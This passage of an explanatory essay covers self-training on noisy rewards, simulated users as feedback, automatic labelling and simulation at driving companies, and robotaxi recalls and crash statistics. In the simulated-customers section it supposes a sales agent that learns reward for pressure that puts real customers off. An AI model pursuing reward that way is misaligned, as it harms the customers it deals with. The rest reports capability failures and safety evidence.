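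They then deliberately corrupted the true rewards. Flipping a random share $\varepsilon$ of them shrinks the average update to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its length but leaves its direction unchanged, so with 30% flipped, the model still moves the right way at 40% of the strength. When they instead flipped the same share by a single rule, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. The finding holds for single updates, and models trained on true answers still did better in the end.

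If the detector mislabels a few pictures of bags for unrelated reasons, retraining may well remove the errors. But if it mistakes bags for pedestrians because both are upright and moving, every such label reinforces the same error, and a larger collection of pictures won't help.

### Conditions for useful self-training

The model's starting ability matters a great deal. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared two families of language models. Models with extensive earlier training in a subject improved even with noisy or self-made rewards. The others quickly reached high rewards in training but got little better at new problems. One of the weaker models improved after the team first trained it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning steps.

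An independent check can also correct a mistake that many attempts share. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second model turn each attempted solution into a short program and run it. Attempts that the program confirmed got extra votes. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, which the models had also practised on without the answers.

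| Model | Before | After plain voting | After voting with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.0% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 21.0% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.1% | 35.4% | 38.2% |

Most of the gain came from plain majority voting, which is strong evidence that self-training doesn't always make models worse. Some of the gain may reflect better use of a tight limit on answer length, since Qwen-3-4B initially solved none of the problems in the hardest set. The checks added two or three points on average, and more on the hardest problems, where the majority was wrong more often.

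Breaking a task into parts is another way to get better labels. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models labelled increasingly large problems for their own training. On a problem about the longest run in a sequence, the share of correct labels fell from 87.1% to 54.9% over successive rounds when the models answered directly. It stayed above 96% when they combined answers to smaller problems and filtered the results.

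Some true labels may still be necessary, though perhaps not many. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of collapse in language models. It describes a method that obtains true answers for the questions where a wrong label would distort training most. This method prevented collapse, whereas other ways of choosing the questions did not. Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of problems with known answers to show when to stop training.

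### Simulated people as feedback

Developers also use language models to play the people an agent will deal with. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service. Each simulated customer was given part of a real conversation and wrote the next reply. After a sales pitch, 75.2% of the simulated customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 45.3% of the real ones. After a push to close the sale, 10.7% of the simulated customers resisted, compared with 18.9% of the real ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made it more resistant in general, but it then underestimated the interest of people who later bought. Chen did not train a sales agent on these replies, but one that learned from them would earn reward for pressure that puts real customers off. Simulated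 users can also make an agent look less capable than it is with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-service agent with both. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans, but on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time. Part of this difference is probably chance, because the team had sorted the tasks by only five simulated attempts each.

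### Automatic labelling in driving companies

Driving companies have described systems much like our detector, except that their labelling software works on recordings, so it can use what happened later. In 2021, Charles Qi and colleagues at Waymo published a system that follows each object through a whole lidar recording, combines the measurements from all the frames and draws the object's outline. For vehicles, they found the labels about as accurate as human labels. They also used such labels to train a smaller detector.

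Tesla has described a similar approach. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, said that the company labelled video clips with large networks that were too slow to run in a car, also used radar data, and had people check the results. Customers' cars also ran new software in the background. More than 200 automatic triggers, such as a disagreement between camera and radar, selected clips for the next round of labelling. In 2022, Tesla said that its computers could label 10,000 trips in 12 hours, which it estimated would take people 5 million hours.

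Hindsight, extra sensors and human checks supply information that the detector in the car didn't have. A bag that looks like a pedestrian in one frame may float over a parked car two seconds later, and software that uses the whole recording could correct the label. But if that software learned from the same pictures as the detector, it could give the bag the same wrong label in every frame. Waymo's 2021 results cover vehicles and pedestrians, and Tesla's figures concern speed, so neither measures how often automatic labelling mislabels a plastic bag.

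## Robotaxis on public roads

The companies that label recordings automatically also train and test their cars in simulation, and some of those cars now carry passengers without a driver. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. In the United States, companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and file a recall when they find a safety defect. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update. But they don't have to report a needless stop that hurts no one, so false alarms are much harder to count than collisions.

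### Braking for debris that was not there

The most detailed public evidence on false alarms comes from injuries to test drivers, who sit behind the wheel while the software drives. In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch reported that it had found at least 24 such injuries from 2024 and 2025 in the records of the US workplace-safety agency. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), lists sixteen at contractors for Waymo and up to eight at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Most of these drivers suffered sprains, back pain or whiplash because the car braked or swerved suddenly, not because it hit anything.

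Some of the cases look like false alarms. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that Zoox drivers described repeated hard braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist. A Phoenix driver for a Waymo contractor missed more than 150 days of work after a braking event that nobody could explain. In at least two other cases, a Waymo car braked hard for no clear reason.

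Other injuries had different causes. One Waymo car braked for real children in its path, and its test driver was off work for 175 days, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Some Zoox cars stopped abruptly because an internal fault had shut down the whole driving system. We therefore can't use the number of injuries to count false alarms. Most needless braking also presumably injures nobody and never enters these records.

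Waymo responded that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles its cars have driven with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with millions of test miles. BGR's summaries of these replies include no rate of needless braking per mile.

NHTSA had already opened an inquiry into Zoox over this problem in May 2024, after motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox cars that had braked suddenly (The Washington Times, 2024). Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, and NHTSA closed the inquiry after confirming that an update had solved the problem. Yet Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026 when the software wrongly detected something. Zoox says it fixed the defect covered by the recall. Both accounts can be true if the update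 removed one cause of needless braking but left others.

Tesla's best-known case involves driver assistance, where a person remains responsible for the car. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Owners reported that the cars braked unexpectedly at highway speed, sometimes repeatedly on one trip. NHTSA knew of no resulting crashes or injuries when it opened the inquiry. Many owners blamed Tesla's 2021 decision to stop fitting radar to these models, but the complaints alone aren't enough to confirm that this caused the braking.

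An earlier Tesla recall involved a fault that would have looked to drivers like a badly trained detector. In October 2021, an update made some Teslas give false collision warnings or brake for no reason, and Tesla recalled 11,704 cars. It traced the fault to a failed connection between two chips, which made the vision networks run irregularly and misjudge the speed of other vehicles.

### Misread people in Tempe and San Francisco

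On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each switch it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

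The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but did not brake for a full second. Uber had programmed this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over, but the operator had been looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

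We can estimate what the delay cost. The car was travelling at about 69 km/h, or 19.2 m/s, so it was about 23 metres away when the software recognised the danger. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced its speed at that point to

$$\sqrt{19.2^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 23} \approx 6.8 \text{ m/s},$$

which is about 25 km/h. The actual impact speed was about 63 km/h. The estimate ignores the time the brakes take to respond, but a pedestrian is far more likely to survive a collision at 25 km/h.

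The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's weak safety procedures. The unstable labels were a perception error, but people had written the rules that discarded the past positions and delayed the braking. The labels would have done less harm in a system that kept track of a moving object regardless of its label.

Five years later, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, made an error that hardly any person would make. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car moved to pull over, as programmed, and dragged her about six metres. A person who has just run someone over knows not to move the car, even without practice. Cruise later recalled 950 cars.

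### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has the largest driverless fleet in the US and the longest series of recalls. The table lists eight of them. The number of cars recalled rises mainly because the fleet has grown.

| Recall | Cars | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Mispredicted the path of a pickup truck on tow |
| June 2024 | 672 | Drove into a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Ran into gates, chains and similar barriers |
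| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Stopped for a police officer, then moved off too early |

A tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out across two lanes. Waymo's software predicted that the pickup would move in a different direction from the tow truck. One Waymo car hit the pickup, and another hit it a few minutes later. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake in turn, but both cars were running the same software.

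The utility pole crash is more directly relevant to the plastic bag. Waymo said that its perception software gives objects a damage score and had given the pole a low one. A car seems to need this kind of estimate to drive through a bag. But the estimate can also be too low, and here that error contributed to a car hitting a solid post. The map also lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the lane.

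Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, and its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains how this led some of them to pass stopped school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had detected a school bus with flashing red lights, and was stopping or waiting for it, sometimes drove on because the software calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour, and there were no collisions.

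Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether it had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses. That majority is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and nearly a year had passed since, with a growing fleet.

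In the flood case, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely. When it filed the recall, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

Waymo's freeway errors continued after an update meant to prevent them. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes these errors to software that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo updated the fleet in June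 and gradually resumed freeway trips. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury. California's motor-vehicle department barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

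One incident involved a rolling roadblock, in which a police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic. A Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by such a roadblock the first time but staying behind the police car. Although this is one driver's memory, the incident fits the definition of a human-unlike error well, because a person who doesn't know the manoeuvre can still infer that they shouldn't pass a weaving police car.

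The last recall in the table followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The Waymo car obeyed the officer until something blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A person would assume that an officer hidden behind a passing van is still there. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November.

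### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These errors coexist with a good safety record. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries, than its benchmark for human drivers over the same distance. The 95% reduction means about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected from the benchmark. But the benchmark excludes freeways, where most of the 2026 recall incidents happened.

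*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports similar results from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, than human drivers. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

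Most of Waymo's serious crashes also seem to be other people's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 from August 2025 to March 2026 and judged that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. Evidence on deaths is still limited. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect only about three over all the miles Waymo has driven, even if its cars were no safer than average. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) answers its own question with "We Don't Know".

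Needless braking might show up in the figures for rear-end crashes, which account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes. These crashes are only 48% below the human benchmark, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. But the figures don't separate cars hit after a needless stop from cars hit while waiting at a red light. Even justified braking can lead to crashes. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes how a Waymo car in Phoenix braked for a cat, and several cars behind ran into it and each other.

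Other companies are harder to judge because, unlike Waymo, they do not publish their driverless mileage. The news site Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed about once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers, according to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*. The estimate is based on only 14 crashes over about 800,000 miles, and companies have to report minor bumps that people usually don't. In the IIHS study, only 22% of the crashes companies reported were serious enough that a typical driver would have told the police. Zoox says its vehicles are safer than human drivers but, according to SlashGear, gave no specific data.

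### What companies disclose about simulation

Waymo has described its use of simulation in the most detail. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a system with three parts: the driver, a simulator that both trains and tests it, and a critic that evaluates its driving. *Waymo AI*, bengravell's personal commentary on that post, matches these to the agent, environment and reward of reinforcement learning. All three are smaller models that learned from larger "teacher" models, which share a common base. A separate safety check, which may not be a learned model, reviews the driver's proposed actions.

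In a later post, Waymo (2026) explains that the simulated traffic reacts to the car, which makes reinforcement learning possible. The critic checks for bad driving on real roads as well as in simulation, so feedback from the road can correct some errors that the simulator would miss, provided the critic detects them. If the critic also mistook a drifting bag for a pedestrian, it would not flag the needless stop.

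Waymo has used its world model to generate encounters with a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur and a tumbleweed the size of a car. Engineers can also take a recorded drive and change the weather, the other traffic or the car's own actions. In the announcement, Waymo doesn't say how much of this simulation it uses for training and how much for testing, or how the car's response to the tumbleweed affects its score.

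Tesla relies more on recordings from customers' cars, but it also uses simulation. At a company event in 2021, Ashok Elluswamy, who led the Autopilot software team, said that networks in Tesla's cars had learned partly from about 371 million simulated images. In 2025, he described a learned simulator that generates video for all of a car's cameras and responds to the car's actions. Tesla can use the simulator to test driving software and to train that software by reinforcement learning. Zoox and the driverless-truck company Aurora have also described testing software in simulation before putting it on the road.

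### Tracing an error to its training

Public evidence rarely shows whether simulation is to blame when a robotaxi does something odd. The same software also learns from real driving, and some of its behaviour comes from rules that people wrote. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, flooding and construction zones. The filings describe what went wrong inside the software, sometimes quite precisely, but not which data or rewards produced the fault.

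In February 2026, Waymo showed its world model generating a suburban street under water, with furniture floating in it. In April, one of its cars detected real floodwater and drove on. The driving software may never have trained on flooded streets, or it may have trained on them with a reward that favoured slowing down over stopping. Waymo may also have used such scenes only for demonstrations. Real recordings could also be responsible, since they contain many shallow puddles that a car can safely drive through and few deep floods.

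The school-bus error is easier to trace because Waymo identified the update that triggered it and the two aims that conflicted, stopping for the bus and not blocking it. Models that predict what other road users will do can learn from real recordings, simulated traffic or both, and the filing doesn't specify which Waymo used. A simulated test could have revealed the conflict if it had included enough stopped school buses and run each scene for long enough. Waymo didn't catch the error in testing before release, but we can't conclude that simulated feedback caused it.

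A company could settle the question by training two versions of the software, one with simulated experience and one without, and testing whether each one drives past the bus in recordings of the incident. Only the companies have the data and computers to do this.

### Tests that share the gaps in training

For deployment, it may matter more whether a test could have found the error. If the training simulator contains no plastic bags, and the company tests the car in that simulator or another with the same objects, the car can drive a billion simulated miles without stopping needlessly for a bag, because it never meets one. Fail2Drive found weaknesses in its models by adding objects that were missing from their training.

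A small gap in coverage can dominate the result. Let $q$ be the share of real encounters that resemble something in the test simulator, $p_{\text{in}}$ the failure rate in those encounters and $p_{\text{out}}$ the failure rate in the rest. The overall rate is

$$p = q\,p_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose the simulator covers 99% of encounters, and the car fails in 1 in 10,000 of those but in half of the remaining 1%. The overall failure rate is then about 0.51%, or 1 in 196, which is 51 times the rate measured in simulation. More runs in the same simulator would give a more precise estimate of $p_{\text{in}}$, the failure rate in the encounters it covers, but no information about $p_{\text{out}}$, the failure rate in the rest.

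Real encounters don't have this gap, but collecting enough of them takes a long time. If a car fails with probability $p$ in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, we need this chance to be no more than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

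The statistical rule of three requires about 30,000 encounters in a row without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a car's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. If a car meets a drifting bag once every 1,000 miles, 30,000 encounters take 30 million miles. Waymo's fleet would have needed about two months to drive that far in the spring of 2026, and a company with 100 cars would need years. The count starts again if an update changes how the car responds to bags.

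Waymo's own figures illustrate the rule. It reports no crashes with serious injuries in three of its cities, but it has driven very different distances in them. The upper limit in the table for each city is 3 divided by the number of miles driven there.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
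| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, a clean record is strong evidence that the cars cause or suffer fewer serious injuries than human drivers would. In Austin, the limit is only just below the benchmark. In Atlanta, the limit is above the benchmark, so a clean record there could be luck.

### The price of fewer false alarms

A company that receives complaints about needless braking can require more evidence before the car brakes. Suppose a fleet encounters 10,000 real emergencies and 10 million harmless objects. At the original setting, the software misses 10 of the emergencies (0.1%) and brakes for 10,000 of the harmless objects (0.1%). A stricter setting cuts the false alarms to 1,000 but raises the missed emergencies to 100.

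The stricter setting would please passengers by preventing 9,000 needless stops, but it could also injure more people. If 1 in 1,000 needless stops injures someone and half of the 90 additional misses do, the setting prevents 9 injuries and causes 45. With other numbers, it could be the safer choice. The companies need to know both rates, but misses are too rare to measure well except in simulation, where the result again depends on which objects the simulator contains. Uber's one-second delay was an extreme version of this tradeoff because it suppressed braking even after the software had recognised the danger.

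Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error. Waymo and Zoox combine cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras. If a camera system and a lidar system each misread 1 object in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will misread 1 object in a million. If the lidar system also misreads a tenth of the objects that the camera system misreads, both will misread 1 in 10,000. An extra sensor would not have corrected Waymo's errors in the flood and school-bus cases, because the cars had detected what mattered and then chose the wrong action.

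### Shared updates and remote help

Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so an error in one is usually an error in all. Waymo estimated in its filings that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. A single fix can also reach the whole fleet within days or weeks. Waymo's first known school-bus incident of this kind occurred on 22 September 2025, and the last car received the fix eight weeks later, sooner than anyone could have retrained 3,000 human drivers. The later incidents show that distributing a fix is easier than making sure it covers every variant, as the developers of Go programs also found.

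Companies can limit the damage by releasing an update to a few cars first. This works well for common errors, but a small group of cars may not run into a rare one. Suppose 150 cars receive an update that makes them drive past 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses, and each car meets one stopped school bus a week. Over four weeks, the group has 600 encounters and a 45% chance of making the error at least once. After a release to 3,000 cars, the error would occur about three times a week.

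Remote staff can advise a car that requests help. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its response teams are in the US and abroad and that their members must hold a driving licence. After the construction-zone incidents, Waymo made more remote assistance available to cars that enter such zones. But a car won't request help if its software doesn't detect its own error. If it classifies a bag as a pedestrian with high confidence, it will brake without requesting help.

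Remote help can also fail if many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, usually by treating them as four-way stops. Some sent requests to remote staff to confirm that this was right. Each request was a reasonable precaution for a single car, but so many arrived together that the answers were delayed, and cars blocked traffic while they waited. Waymo said afterwards that it would let its cars act with more confidence during outages.

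### Safety cases and rules on simulated evidence

Since no single test can establish that a car is safe, companies combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads in a safety case, a structured argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable. Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe Waymo's version in *Building a credible case for safety*. The company itself decides whether to release the software. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) assigns roles to a steering committee and a Safety Board, which also decided on the recalls described above.

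US federal rules require very little simulated evidence in advance. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no driving test for software. NHTSA mostly intervenes afterwards, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. States can add conditions. California requires permits and has long required companies to certify that they tested their cars under controlled conditions that resemble the intended area of operation as closely as practicable.

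United Nations rules, which many countries apply but the US does not, require approval before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allows manufacturers to use simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to stage on a track or public road. Manufacturers must show that the simulator is valid for those situations and compare its results with physical tests. Countries have since used the same UN forum to work on broader rules for automated driving, based on a safety case and audits of the manufacturer.

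The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to show what their simulation tools can do, how accurately the tools reproduce real data, whether the data and algorithms are sound, what training users need, and whether the tools suit the driving system's intended conditions. It also gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show this through road driving alone. At an average of 20 mph, that is 600 million miles, more than twice the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

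Regulators therefore have to accept simulated evidence for the rarest dangers, and it is sensible to require manufacturers to compare the simulator with physical tests. But the comparison covers only situations that someone thought to stage. If neither the simulator nor the test track includes a drifting plastic bag, their results can match perfectly and the car may still brake for the first bag it encounters. An approval authority could reduce this risk by choosing some of the test objects itself and keeping them secret from the manufacturer until the day of the test.
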